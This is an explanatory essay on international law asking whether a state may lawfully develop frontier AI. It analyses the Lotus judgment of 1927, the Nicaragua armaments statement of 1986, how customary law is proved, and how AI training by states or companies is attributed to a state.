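# The Lotus Presumption, the Nicaragua Statement on Armaments, and the Legality of Building Frontier AI

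## What makes a state's act unlawful in international law?

The Lotus presumption is the view that a state may act as it chooses unless a rule of international law binding on it forbids the act. It is named after a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the League of Nations era. In 1986 its successor, the International Court of Justice, made a narrower statement in a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States, saying that no rule limits a state's level of armaments except rules that the state has accepted. Both statements bear on whether a state may build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training stronger ones. Few rules were written for that work, so its legality depends largely on how international law treats an act that no specific rule covers.

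Suppose State A hosts a company that is training a model more capable than any existing one. State B believes the model endangers it, and no treaty between the two mentions AI. B wants the training to stop and wants to accuse A of breaking the law. Even if B's alarm is well founded, B must identify an obligation that binds A and show that A's own conduct breached it.

### Where a rule binding on State A could come from

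Lawyers start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty under which the Court works. It lists three sources of law: treaties, international custom and general principles of law. A treaty binds the states that have consented to it and, with few exceptions, no others, so an agreement about AI between A and some third state would normally give B no claim. General principles are those that national legal systems share, such as the duty to act in good faith or to make good a loss one has wrongfully caused. Courts use them mostly to fill gaps, often in procedure and remedies, and it is hard to see how B could derive a ban on training a model from any of them.

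Judgments rank lower because Article 38 admits judicial decisions and scholarly writings only as a subsidiary means of finding out what the rules are. Under Article 59 of the Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case. The 1927 and 1986 statements therefore do not themselves bind A or B. They matter as far as they describe the law correctly, and a dictum, a statement that the court did not need in order to decide its case, carries even less authority.

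That leaves custom as B's most promising source, because a customary rule binds states even if they have signed no treaty. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules, shown by the general practice of states and their belief, called *opinio juris*, that the law requires the practice. Custom can also confer a right, in which case *opinio juris* is the belief that the law allows the practice.

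### How custom is proved

The fullest official guide is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), written by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify and develop international law. The Commission requires separate proof of state practice and *opinio juris*. It calls a shared belief without practice "mere aspiration", and it treats a widespread practice without *opinio juris* as only a usage, which states may drop when they like.

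The Asylum case of 1950 arose after Colombia sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy in Lima and claimed the right to decide, in a way that bound Peru, that his offence was political. The International Court of Justice looked at how Latin American states had handled such cases and rejected Colombia's alleged rule. It found "so much uncertainty and contradiction" in their practice, and so much influence from political convenience, that it could not identify any constant usage that states accepted as law.

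Prohibitions are harder to prove than most rules because states obey them by doing nothing, which leaves little evidence. The Commission therefore expects such cases to depend on whether states abstain because they believe the law requires it. Most states have never trained a frontier model, but the obvious explanation is that they lack the money, the chips or the engineers, so B could not use their abstention as evidence of a prohibition. B would need to find states that could build such models, held back, and explained that the law required them to. Restraint of that kind would weigh heavily, since the Commission treats practice that burdens a state or goes against its interests as more likely to reflect a legal belief.

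A state's failure to protest can also count, and according to the United Nations commentary it may be particularly significant when the state knows of a concrete act that does immediate damage to its interests. It is debatable whether a training run in another country does such damage, because the danger B fears may be months or years away. A cautious government in B's place would protest early.

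Under the fourth of the International Law Commission's conclusions on customary law, only the conduct of states and international organisations counts as practice that forms custom, though the conduct of others, such as AI companies, may help in assessing what states do. If every leading AI company agreed to stop training for a year, the agreement would not create a customary rule. If governments then ordered the stop and cited international law as the justification, their orders would be evidence of such a rule.

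B can also argue by deduction. The Commission accepts some deduction, "to be employed with caution", where a possible rule operates against the background of a more general customary rule. B could then argue, without showing a state practice specific to AI, that an established general duty, such as a state's duty not to let activities under its control cause significant damage to other states, already covers a dangerous training run. Deduction helps in applying the two-element test but does not replace it, so B would still have to show that the general duty has the content and reach that B's argument requires.

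If B fails on all of this, the Commission's conclusion is that the alleged prohibition does not exist. That does not automatically give A a right to train the model. Custom can also contain permissive rules, which authorise acts, and A may be no better able to prove a permission than B is to prove a prohibition. If neither can, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proving custom, a general question that the Commission expressly left aside. The Lotus presumption resolves it in A's favour by placing the burden on B.

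### Objectors, and rules from which nobody can object

Custom binds all states, with one exception that would interest A. A state that objects to a customary rule while the rule is forming is exempt from it for as long as it maintains the objection. The Commission requires the state to express the objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. In the classic example, the Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case of 1951, Britain relied on a ten-mile limit for the lines that coastal states draw across the mouths of their bays. The Court found that no such general rule existed, and added that the limit would in any event not apply to Norway, which had always opposed any attempt to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

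If states began to treat training above some capability level as forbidden, A could escape the emerging rule by objecting from the start, but not by waiting to object until the rule had settled. A government that wants to keep its AI industry free of future customary rules therefore has a reason to object early, just as B has a reason to protest.

A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is one from which no derogation is permitted, a definition that Orakhelashvili's *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* traces to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. Two states cannot agree to set such a norm aside, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), a state also cannot exempt itself by persistently objecting to the norm. An annex lists examples: the prohibitions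 of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery and torture, together with the basic rules of humanitarian law and the right of peoples to self-determination.

Nothing in that list concerns the building of a technology. The omission is not conclusive, because the list is not exhaustive and the International Law Commission confined it to norms it had already referred to in earlier work. The stronger reason for leaving peremptory rules out of B's case is that a rule is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts both the rule and its non-derogable character, and no ban on building frontier AI has that acceptance. Peremptory rules do limit what A may do with a model once it has one. For instance, A may not use it to wage a war of aggression.

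### The two elements of a wrongful act

Once B has found a rule, it must show that A broke it. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts are the standard statement of what this requires. Courts and governments rely on them widely as a statement of custom, although the Articles are not a treaty. Under the Articles, an act or omission is internationally wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches an international obligation binding on that state at the time.

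Damage is not a separate requirement. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), concludes that a state can therefore incur responsibility while it is still developing an AI system, before the system has hurt anyone, if the development itself breaches an obligation. So B need not wait for a catastrophe if it can point to a breach. Without a breach, a state that causes harm incurs no responsibility, and B has no claim under the Articles even for a serious loss.

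A's domestic law also does not settle whether A has breached international law. Training that is legal in A may still put A in breach, and a company's violation of A's licensing statute does not by itself mean that A has wronged B.

Whether A has acted unlawfully affects how B may respond. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoing state comply with its obligations. For example, B might stop performing a trade agreement with A until the training ends. The Articles permit this only in response to a prior wrongful act, and only if B meets further conditions. If A has committed no wrongful act, B is itself in breach, and A may be entitled to take countermeasures against it. B can still respond in ways that break no obligation, such as refusing to sell A things it never promised to sell.

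### When the state builds the model, and when a company does

Attribution is simple where a government trains the model itself, so whether the act is unlawful depends on whether it breaches an international obligation. The conduct of state organs is the conduct of the state under Article 4 of the Articles. Article 5 extends this to bodies that exercise governmental authority, and Article 8 to people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Boutin expects no significant hurdles to attribution when state organs or state-controlled entities develop military AI, or when a state buys a system.

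On breach, Boutin argues that states must build their existing obligations into a military system from the design stage, and must halt or rework a project once it is clear that the system cannot comply. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states parties to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare under development. Boutin's argument is persuasive for a targeting system but weaker for a general-purpose model, which may never become a means of warfare. It supports a ban only where compliance is impossible, so for most projects it implies only a duty to build carefully.

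The question of attribution arises again for a model's actions after its release. For military systems that run with almost no human control, Boutin attributes the conduct to the state through the people who decided to deploy them. She also considers treating a highly autonomous future AI as itself an agent of the state, which would bring in Article 8 and perhaps Article 7, under which a state is responsible even for agents who exceed their instructions. She finds this problematic because it implies that AI systems have their own legal standing, and she prefers to focus on human decisions. That approach works less well when a company rather than a ministry decided to deploy the system.

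Private companies build most frontier models, which makes attribution harder, because a company's conduct is generally not the conduct of the state where it operates. Public funding alone does not change this. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the general conduct of the *contra* rebels to the United States, although the United States had financed, trained, supplied and organised them. Attribution would have required the United States to have effective control of the operations in which the alleged violations took place. By that standard, a subsidy, cheap electricity or a large government contract would not make a company's training run an act of State A, but detailed government direction of the run might.

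B must therefore complain about something that A did or failed to do. Boutin calls this derived responsibility, in which the state is not responsible for the company's conduct but may be responsible for its own failure to take measures that an obligation required. Her example is human rights law, which requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people from private actors, including by passing new regulation when new technology makes it necessary. She adds that when a company is transnational, a state must still regulate the part within its jurisdiction. These are duties of due diligence, so the state must take the measures one could reasonably expect of it but does not have to guarantee the result. They also mainly protect people within A's own jurisdiction, so they are an awkward basis for B to complain about danger to people in B.

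B thus needs an obligation on A not to build if the builder is a state laboratory, but an obligation on A to stop or supervise others if the builder is a company. The first obligation does not always imply the second. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 contains both. In Article I each party undertakes never to develop or produce the weapons, and in Article IV it undertakes to prohibit and prevent anyone else from doing so on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control.

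## What did the Lotus judgment of 1927 decide?

The Lotus presumption comes from a criminal prosecution that followed an accident at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) relied on facts that the French and Turkish governments both accepted. Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus*, bound for Constantinople, collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, five or six nautical miles north of Cape Sigri on Lesbos. The *Boz-Kourt* broke in two and sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. The crew of the *Lotus* saved ten people and sailed on, reaching Constantinople the next day.

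On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him and Hassan Bey, the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*, without first telling the French consul-general. After the victims' families complained, the public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter. Demons objected that a Turkish court had no jurisdiction to try him. The criminal court in Stamboul overruled the objection and on 15 September sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier sentence.

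France protested at once, and Turkey replied that it had no objection to taking the dispute to the Court at The Hague. In October 1926 the two governments signed a special agreement, the document by which states submit a particular dispute to a court. They asked the Court whether Turkey had acted in conflict with the principles of international law by prosecuting Demons, "and if so, what principles". If it had, the Court was to set the compensation. France claimed 6,000 Turkish pounds. The Court did not have to decide who had caused the collision or whether Demons had received a fair trial.

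The reference to principles of international law came from Article 15 of the Convention of Lausanne of 1923, which applied those principles to questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties. The Convention was part of the peace settlement between Turkey and the Allied Powers, which abolished the Capitulations, the centuries-old regime under which foreign consuls had tried their own nationals in Turkey. France argued from the drafting history that the phrase had a narrower meaning in the Convention, because Turkey had proposed a clause covering crimes committed in third states and the Allied delegates had resisted it. The Court thought the words clear enough without the drafting history and took them to mean the law in force between all independent nations, so it had to decide the dispute under general international law.

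### Who had to produce a rule

The two governments disagreed about whether Turkey needed a permissive rule to exercise jurisdiction (paragraph 41 in the World Courts edition of the judgment). France said that a Turkish court needed a title to jurisdiction recognised by international law. Turkey said that its courts had jurisdiction unless a principle of international law prevented it, so France had to identify a prohibitive rule.

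The Court sided with Turkey. Its first reason was narrow and came from the special agreement, in which the parties had asked which principles, if any, Turkey had violated, not which principles allowed the prosecution. If the Court had stopped there, its decision would have rested only on how the two governments worded their question.

The Court said that the same approach was "also dictated by the very nature and existing conditions of international law". It gave its reasons in paragraph 44. International law governs relations between independent states, and the rules that bind them come from their own will, as they express it in treaties or in usages that they generally accept as law. The Court concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

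The "therefore" depends on an assumption that the Court did not defend, which is that a state is free to do whatever no binding rule forbids. If every rule needs the consent of states, nobody may invent a restriction to which states have not agreed. But it does not obviously follow that a state is free wherever no restriction exists, because a rule giving Turkey the freedom to try a French officer might need consent too. Several of the dissenting judges attacked the Court on this point.

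### Power abroad and power at home

The Court then set opposite defaults for a state's exercise of power abroad and within its own territory. Abroad, the default is prohibition. A state may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless a permissive rule from custom or a treaty allows it, which the Court called the "first and foremost restriction" on a state.

The Court said that states are generally free to exercise jurisdiction within their own territory, even over events abroad. International law leaves them "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and the jurisdiction of their courts to people, property and acts outside their territory, and prohibitive rules limit that discretion only in certain cases.

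Both defaults apply to the events of August 1926. Turkish police could arrest Demons in Constantinople for something that had happened at sea. But the Court said that if a Turkish warship at the scene had sent an officer aboard the *Lotus* to take evidence, this would "undoubtedly" have been contrary to international law. The default against exercising power abroad would also bar State B from sending agents to disable a data centre in State A.

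The Court gave practical reasons for the discretion states had within their own territory. States had adopted very different rules about the reach of their laws, and other states had not objected. Governments in Europe and America were trying to draft conventions that would narrow the differences, and the Court understood these efforts as attempts to limit a discretion that states still had. It also thought France's approach unworkable. Because Article 15 covered civil as well as criminal cases, under that approach a court would have to cite a universally accepted rule permitting it to act each time it dealt with events abroad, and in many cases it would find none and be unable to act.

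Unlike the argument in paragraph 44, these reasons describe what states had done about jurisdiction by 1927. The Court rejected a general prohibition by looking at international law "as it stands at present". On that argument, a different practice could have produced a different default.

### Why the Court said that either approach led to the same place

Criminal law might still have been a special case, since states had long seen the power to punish as closely tied to their territory. The Court accepted that territory is the basis of criminal law in every legal system. But it noted that nearly all systems also punish some offences committed abroad, in ways that vary from state to state. It concluded that the territorial character of criminal law is not an absolute principle of international law.

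In paragraphs 51 to 54 the Court compared the two approaches. Under Turkey's approach, each state may decide how far its criminal law reaches unless a restriction applies. Under France's, a state's criminal law ends at its border, and the usual exceptions, such as trying its own nationals for crimes committed abroad, rest on special permissive rules.

The Court then assumed, for the sake of argument, that France's approach was right. No treaty generally banned states from punishing acts committed abroad, so the ban would have to exist in custom and cover a case like this one. Proving that custom would mean proving a restriction on states' freedom to make criminal law. The Court concluded that, on either approach, it had to look for a rule that forbade Turkey to prosecute Demons, and to do so in precedents closely resembling his case. If it found no prohibition covering collisions, this would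 be "tantamount to a special permissive rule".

The comparison is less neutral than it appears because it adopts Turkey's starting point. The Court required France to prove the territorial system but assumed the freedom of states without proof. A judge who began from the territorial system would ask Turkey to show the exception.

Wani (2026), in *常設国際司法裁判所Lotus号事件判決の再検討（1）*, a Japanese-language reexamination of the judgment and the parties' written pleadings, argues that the choice of approach decided the case. States had rarely prosecuted anyone over a collision at sea unless the ship involved flew their flag. Under Turkey's approach, this did not count against Turkey, because states might have held back for non-legal reasons. Under France's approach, Turkey would have lost, because a permissive rule needs a general practice of prosecuting and there was none. Wani concludes that the Court's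 statement that both approaches give the same result cannot be taken at face value. He also cites an earlier scholar, Akira Kotera, who found the Court's argument somewhat forced as an answer to France's approach.

Wani also points out a difference between the French text, which is authoritative, and the English. In the French, the lack of a prohibition would take on the *appearance* of a special permissive rule, which is a weaker claim than the English "tantamount".

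### The search for a prohibition

France offered three arguments for a prohibition. The first was that a state may not punish a foreigner for an offence abroad merely because the victim was its national. The Court did not decide whether this was correct, because Turkey had another basis for the prosecution. The Court held that Demons's alleged negligence had its effect, the deaths, on the *Boz-Kourt*, which it equated with Turkish territory. Courts in many countries, including France, already treated an offence as committed at home if one of its elements, and especially its effects, had occurred there. The Court knew of no government that had protested against this practice.

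France's second argument was that the flag state alone has jurisdiction over everything that happens aboard its ship on the high seas. The Court agreed that no other state may exercise authority over the ship while it is at sea. But it reasoned that a ship is in the same position as national territory. If an act in one country has effects in another, the second country may prosecute once it has the offender in custody, and the same should apply when an act on one ship has effects on another.

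France's third argument was that a special custom had developed for collisions, because states other than the flag state rarely prosecuted. The Permanent Court of International Justice replied that this showed only that states had often abstained from prosecuting. To prove a custom, France had to show that they abstained because they were conscious of a duty to do so. The International Law Commission still applies this test to alleged prohibitions.

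The cases the parties cited were divided. An Italian court had convicted the captain of a French ship, the *Oncle-Joseph*, after a collision with the Italian *Ortigia* in 1880, and a French court had later refused to enforce the judgment. A Belgian court had tried the captain of the German steamer *Ekbatana* after a tender it was towing sank a Belgian lightship and killed its crew of ten. Neither the French nor the German government had protested, and the Court thought they very likely would have if they had believed the prosecutions unlawful.

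The Court said it had also searched beyond the parties' arguments and found nothing that precluded the prosecution. France and Turkey therefore had concurrent jurisdiction, meaning each could try the case. Turkey had acted "in virtue of the discretion which international law leaves to every sovereign State".

### Did the presumption decide the case?

The presumption is a dictum if the Court did not need it to reach its result, and there is a good deal to support that view. The Court itself said that the wording of the special agreement was enough to make the case a search for prohibitions, and it claimed that France's approach would have led to the same search.

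The point about effects is even stronger, because once the Court had treated the offence as committed on a Turkish ship, Turkey had something close to the positive title that France was demanding. In his dissent, Judge Loder denied that the offence had taken place on the *Boz-Kourt*, but he conceded that if it had, the complaint against Turkey would fail at once, because every state may try a foreigner for an offence committed on its territory.

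However, Wani's criticism greatly weakens the claim that both approaches lead to the same result. The wording of the special agreement was also less decisive than the Court made it sound, since another dissenter, Lord Finlay, drew the opposite conclusion from it. The Court expressed even its point about effects as the absence of a prohibition, saying that no rule forbade Turkey to regard the offence as committed on its territory.

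Whether the presumption was part of the reasoning that decided the case depends on how much one takes it to cover. The Court had to take some view of who bears the burden when a state tries a foreigner at home for something that happened elsewhere, so that view was part of the reasoning. The Court did not need to say what states may do in general, for instance whether they may build a weapon or a machine, so the sentence about restrictions is a dictum when applied to all state conduct.

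### The vote and the dissents

Twelve judges voted, and they divided six to six. The President, Max Huber, then used his casting vote in Turkey's favour.

The tie makes the vote on collisions look closer than it was. Judge Moore, an American who dissented, agreed with the majority that the flag state does not have exclusive jurisdiction over collisions, and he counted seven votes to five for that conclusion. He dissented only because the prosecution seemed to rest on Article 6 of the Turkish Penal Code, under which Turkey claimed the right to punish foreigners for offences committed abroad against Turks. The Court had avoided ruling on Article 6, reasoning that Turkey might have relied on some other provision and that choosing the wrong one was a matter for Turkish law. Moore thought the article was properly before the Court and contrary to international law. If every state made such a claim,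 he wrote, an inhabitant of a great commercial city could fall under several foreign criminal codes within an hour.

Moore's vote gives less support to the general passage. He said that he had reached his conclusions by a somewhat independent course of reasoning, and he began from each state's exclusive jurisdiction in its own territory. He wrote that this jurisdiction carries a corresponding responsibility for what happens there, and he called it well settled that a state must use due diligence to prevent people within its territory from committing crimes against another nation. Moore, who supplied the seventh vote on collisions, thus attached a duty to territorial freedom, which helps B's argument.

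The other five dissenters rejected the result itself. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* describes Turkey's case as the claim that "every door is open unless it is closed" by treaty or established custom. Loder understood the majority to have accepted that claim, and he thought it contrary to the spirit of international law, which is mostly unwritten and rests on a general consensus. Like the majority, he began from the independence of states, but he took it to mean that no state's criminal law could have force outside its own territory. He considered this a matter of logic that needed no support from custom, and he held that any exception required the consent of other states and had to be read strictly.

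*Dissenting Opinion by M. Weiss* objects to Turkey's claim that its sovereignty was limited only by treaty or custom. Weiss held that sovereignty in criminal matters ends at the frontier, and that the law of the flag applies on the high seas, where no state has territory. In his view, international law came only from the agreement of all nations, and Turkey could not show any such agreement in its favour.

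Lord Finlay attacked the Court's first and narrowest ground. The parties had asked whether Turkey acted in conflict with the *principles* of international law, and he thought the Court distorted this question by requiring France to produce a definite *rule* against the prosecution. In his view, Turkey's actions conflicted with those principles if international law did not authorise them. Finlay also rejected the comparison between a ship and territory, since a ship is a movable object, not a place. He relied on the English *Franconia* case of 1877, in which eleven of thirteen judges held that a victim's death aboard a British ship did not allow an English court to try a German captain for manslaughter.

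Judge Nyholm criticized the presumption most directly. He understood the majority to have created a principle that states have absolute freedom wherever no special rule exists. He thought this confused a fact with a law, because the absence of a rule is a fact about relations between states, while a legal rule, even one that grants freedom, can come about only through the process that makes international law. He added that the law already covered this case, since the territorial principle was established and the exception Turkey needed was not. He conceded, however, that the law seemed to be moving in Turkey's direction.

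Judge Altamira held that a state's freedom to apply its own laws to foreigners depended on the express or tacit consent of the other states concerned, and ended once the directly interested foreign state protested. On its face, this dissent is the most useful to B, which could protest against A's training run and claim that A's freedom had lapsed. But Altamira was writing about two states that both claimed the right to try the same person. If his condition applied to everything a state does at home, every government would have a veto over every other, and nothing in his opinion suggests that he wanted that. He also warned that it would be difficult to stop people from reading the decision more broadly than was intended.

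The five dissents are therefore of limited help to a state that wants to stop another from building something. The dissenters denied that a state may punish a foreigner for conduct elsewhere, but they accepted its authority over its own territory, and Nyholm expressly described each nation as having dominion there. If a company trains a model in state A, A could claim that authority even on the dissenters' approach. State B would have to complain about the harm that crosses the border.

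### What later treaties changed

States later rejected the judgment's result on collisions. Wani reports strong criticism from the shipping world, after which treaty-makers adopted a different rule in Article 11 of the High Seas Convention of 1958 and again in Article 97 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. Under both, only the flag state or the accused's state of nationality may bring criminal proceedings over a collision on the high seas. Finlay had stated essentially this rule in his dissent. Demons was a Frenchman on a French ship, so Turkey could not have tried him under that rule.

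The reasons were largely practical. J. P. A. François, who prepared the International Law Commission's work on the high seas, pointed out in 1951 that the Lotus rule exposed seafarers to prosecution in many countries, and that arresting a captain could immobilise his ship. Wani finds no convincing explanation in the literature for treating collisions differently. He suggests that officers who fear arrest may avoid the nearest port and sail on in a damaged ship, endangering others at sea.

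Both conventions are consistent with the general passage. States disliked a freedom and removed it by treaty, which is how the Court had said states limit their discretion. A supporter of the presumption can therefore cite the conventions as an example of it. But they are weak evidence, because governments that believed in the opposite default would also have had good reason to write a clear rule after a judgment their shipping industries disliked.

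### The narrow and the broad reading

On the broad reading, the Court held that a state may do anything that international law does not prohibit, in any area of conduct. The text gives this reading some support, since the sentence about restrictions refers to independence in general and the argument before it is not limited to courts or criminal law. The dissenters Loder and Nyholm also did much to establish this reading by describing the majority's position that way in order to condemn it.

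On the narrow reading, the Court laid down a rule only about jurisdiction, that a state acting on its own territory needs no special permission to apply its laws to events elsewhere. The surrounding text supports this reading. The paragraph on discretion is about extending laws and the jurisdiction of courts, and all the evidence the Court offered for it concerns jurisdiction. When it turned to France's arguments, the Court also said its examination was "strictly confined to the specific situation in the present case". Later judges have also criticised the broad reading.

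Even the narrow rule has lost support. Many scholars now say that a state needs a recognised basis, such as territory or nationality, before it can apply its law to conduct abroad. Wani, citing Cedric Ryngaert's work on jurisdiction as an example, points out that this amounts to the general prohibition the Court rejected in 1927. Prosecutions like that of Demons may still be lawful under this view, because effects on a state's own territory can serve as a basis.

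Wani's own reading fits neither description neatly. He points to a sentence in paragraph 46 that people often leave out when they quote the passage. In it the Court said that France's view would be tenable if international law generally prohibited states from applying their laws to matters abroad and then allowed exceptions. The Court denied that the law was like that but accepted that it could have been. On this reading, each field of international law may start either from general freedom with particular prohibitions or from a general prohibition with particular permissions, and one has to look at treaties and custom to find out which.

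The use of force is one field that today starts from prohibition, since states may fight only within recognised exceptions. Wani finds the opposite for weapons used in war, where states ban particular kinds, such as chemical and biological weapons, and need no permission to use the rest. He leaves for a later instalment whether the Court also endorsed a general freedom to act where a field contains neither a prohibition nor a permission.

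If the broad reading is right, A can rely on Lotus directly, and B must find a prohibition on training the model. If the narrow reading is right, Lotus does not cover the training run, because A is not applying its law to anyone abroad. B would gain something from the case instead. Suppose that a model trained in A caused deaths in B, and that B's law treated the developers' negligence as manslaughter. By the Court's reasoning about effects, B could prosecute a responsible engineer who later travelled there, although it could not send police into A to arrest him. This would not help B stop the training beforehand, since in Lotus the harm had already happened.

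On Wani's reading, A would have to show that states start out free to build new technology. It probably could, because states have usually restricted particular kinds or uses of dangerous technology, and have not in general required a permissive rule before a state may build something new on its own territory. That conclusion would rest on state practice, however, so a change in practice could undo it. The nearest field with a settled practice is armaments, where A could also cite a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

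## What did the Nicaragua judgment of 1986 say about armaments, and does it cover AI?

A would cite paragraph 269 of the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, which Nicaragua brought against the United States. The Court said that international law has no rules limiting "the level of armaments of a sovereign State" except rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this holds for all states without exception. The paragraph cites no state practice and no earlier judgment, not even Lotus, and neither government had asked the Court how many weapons a state may own. How far A can rely on the statement depends partly on why the Court made it.

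### How the Court came to discuss Nicaragua's army

Nicaragua brought the case in April 1984. The United States had given Nicaragua's new government economic aid after President Somoza fell in 1979, but ended it in 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. It went on to support the *contra* rebels. In early 1984 people paid by a US government agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. US agents also helped plan and support attacks on oil installations and a naval base.

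The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, lost on that point in November 1984 and took no further part in the case. The Court still had to satisfy itself that Nicaragua's claims were well founded in fact and law, so it looked outside the pleadings for possible American justifications, including in the resolutions of Congress.

The International Court of Justice also had to decide the case without applying the most relevant treaties, the United Nations Charter and the Charter of the Organization of American States, because of a reservation the United States had made when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1946. The reservation excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party that the decision would affect was also before the Court, or the United States specially agreed. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, so a ruling on its use of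 force would affect El Salvador, which was not a party to the case. The Court gave effect to the reservation by eleven votes to four.

The United States thought this barred the customary claims too, because in its view the UN Charter had absorbed the customary rules on force. The Court answered that a customary rule continues to exist alongside a treaty rule with the same content. It pointed to Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an "inherent" right of self-defence, and found it hard to see how such a right could be anything but customary. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Oda* objected to this step, arguing that once the reservation applied, the Court should have stopped hearing the claims that depended on the 1946 declaration.

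In paragraph 269, the Court was describing customary law, in which it found no general limit on armaments. It mentioned treaties only as something an individual state may have accepted.

### One of several rejected reasons for intervening

After rejecting the American claim of collective self-defence, the Court turned to a formal finding by Congress, made on 29 July 1985, that Nicaragua had broken its 1979 commitments to the Organization of American States. The last complaint in the finding was that Nicaragua had built up an army "beyond the needs of immediate self-defense", at its people's expense and to the concern of the region. In paragraphs 258 to 269, the Court went through the complaints to decide whether anything in Nicaragua's conduct might legally warrant countermeasures by the United States.

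The Court found that Nicaragua's commitments of 1979 were a political pledge without legal force. It answered the charge that Nicaragua was becoming a Communist dictatorship in paragraph 263, where it held that a state breaks no customary rule by adhering to a doctrine, since holding otherwise would make nonsense of state sovereignty. It answered the complaint about Nicaragua's ties to the Soviet Union by finding that no customary rule stops a state from coordinating its foreign policy with another's.

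Human rights were different, because Nicaragua had ratified treaties on them. The Court objected instead to the use of force as a remedy, saying that a state could not protect human rights by mining ports or arming rebels. The treaties had their own monitoring arrangements, under which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had already visited Nicaragua and written two reports.

The Court then turned to "the militarization of Nicaragua", which the United States thought excessive and proof of aggressive intent. The Court considered it "irrelevant and inappropriate" to judge that allegation because the only rules that could limit Nicaragua's armaments were those Nicaragua had accepted.

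Paragraph 269 is part of an argument against intervention. The Court would not let a powerful state turn its disapproval of another country's politics, allies or army into a legal ground for coercing it. That helps A, since B would also be objecting to something another state does at home. B could answer that the Court's reasoning about coercion doesn't apply to a peaceful claim that only asks a court to declare the training unlawful.

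### Did the Court need to say it?

Most of the reasons for calling paragraph 269 a dictum are in the judgment itself. In paragraph 266 the Court noted that the complaints about ideology and alliances had been political, and that the United States had always confined its legal case to self-defence. The same seems true of the complaint about Nicaragua's army. None of the sixteen rulings the judges voted on concerns the level of armaments. The Court could also have answered this complaint as it answered the one about human rights, by saying that force was the wrong remedy in any event.

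But that answer would not have covered everything the United States had done. The Court found that funding the *contras* was unlawful intervention but not a use of force, and it treated reconnaissance flights over Nicaragua as a violation of sovereignty. If customary law had capped the size of armies, Nicaragua might have been in breach, and a breach can justify countermeasures short of force. The Court had also said that it must consider relevant rules even if no party invokes them. So it had some reason to say whether Nicaragua's army broke a rule.

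This supports a narrow version of the statement, that no rule binding on Nicaragua in the 1980s made its army too large. The wider claim, that no state is subject to any limit it has not accepted, goes further than the Court needed to decide the case. The Court also did not test that claim against evidence, whereas the Permanent Court in Lotus had tested France's alleged custom against past collision cases.

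The claim nevertheless fairly described what governments believed. *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* quotes a 1978 declaration by UN member states that called for reducing arms "by international agreement and mutual example", and it interprets paragraph 269 as support for the view that disarmament is primarily voluntary. In a separate opinion in the Nicaragua case, Judge Lachs listed disarmament among the very few matters that a court cannot decide. The authority of paragraph 269 came up again in 1996, when the Court considered nuclear weapons.

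### Level, kind and use

Congress had complained about the size of Nicaragua's army, and "level" in the Court's phrase "level of armaments" refers to quantity. Governments have often found quantity the hardest thing to agree on. *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how delegates in 1899 adopted declarations restricting the use, but not the possession, of expanding bullets, projectiles dropped from balloons and asphyxiating gases. They could not agree to fix the size of armed forces, naval armaments or military budgets, or to prevent new types of rifles and naval guns.

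The Nicaragua judgment also treats the use of weapons separately from their possession. By fourteen votes to one, the Court held that the United States had broken the law by failing to make known where its mines were, but it did not suggest that owning mines was unlawful. It also held that arming the *contras* was unlawful intervention, regardless of what arms the United States might keep for itself. So paragraph 269 would not protect A if it used a model to attack B or supplied the model to rebels in B.

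It is less clear whether the paragraph covers the kind of weapon. The Court did not single out any type, and a state that may have as many weapons as it likes would seem free to choose which ones. But the complaint was only that Nicaragua was too heavily armed, so the Court had no reason to ask whether custom might forbid a whole category of weapon to every state. It is safer to treat that question as undecided.

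The distinction between the level and the kind of armaments matters for AI because B would object to one model more capable than any before it, not to the number of models A has, and that looks like a complaint about kind. A could reply that capability is also a matter of level, since regulators have measured it by the amount of computation used in training. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie 2026) describes how President Biden's executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and argues that computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. If that is right, a cap on computation would limit the level without reliably restricting the dangerous kind.

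### What counts as acceptance

Taken literally, the Court's words "accepted by the State concerned" mean that a customary limit on armaments binds only states that have individually accepted it. This is stricter than the usual account of custom, under which a rule binds every state except persistent objectors. On a looser reading, a state accepts such a limit by failing to object in time.

If states came to treat training above some level as forbidden, A would argue for the literal reading and B for the looser one. The rest of the judgment does not settle which reading is right. The Court applied the customary rules on force and intervention without suggesting that Nicaragua or the United States could opt out of them, but it also took care to show that both had accepted those rules.

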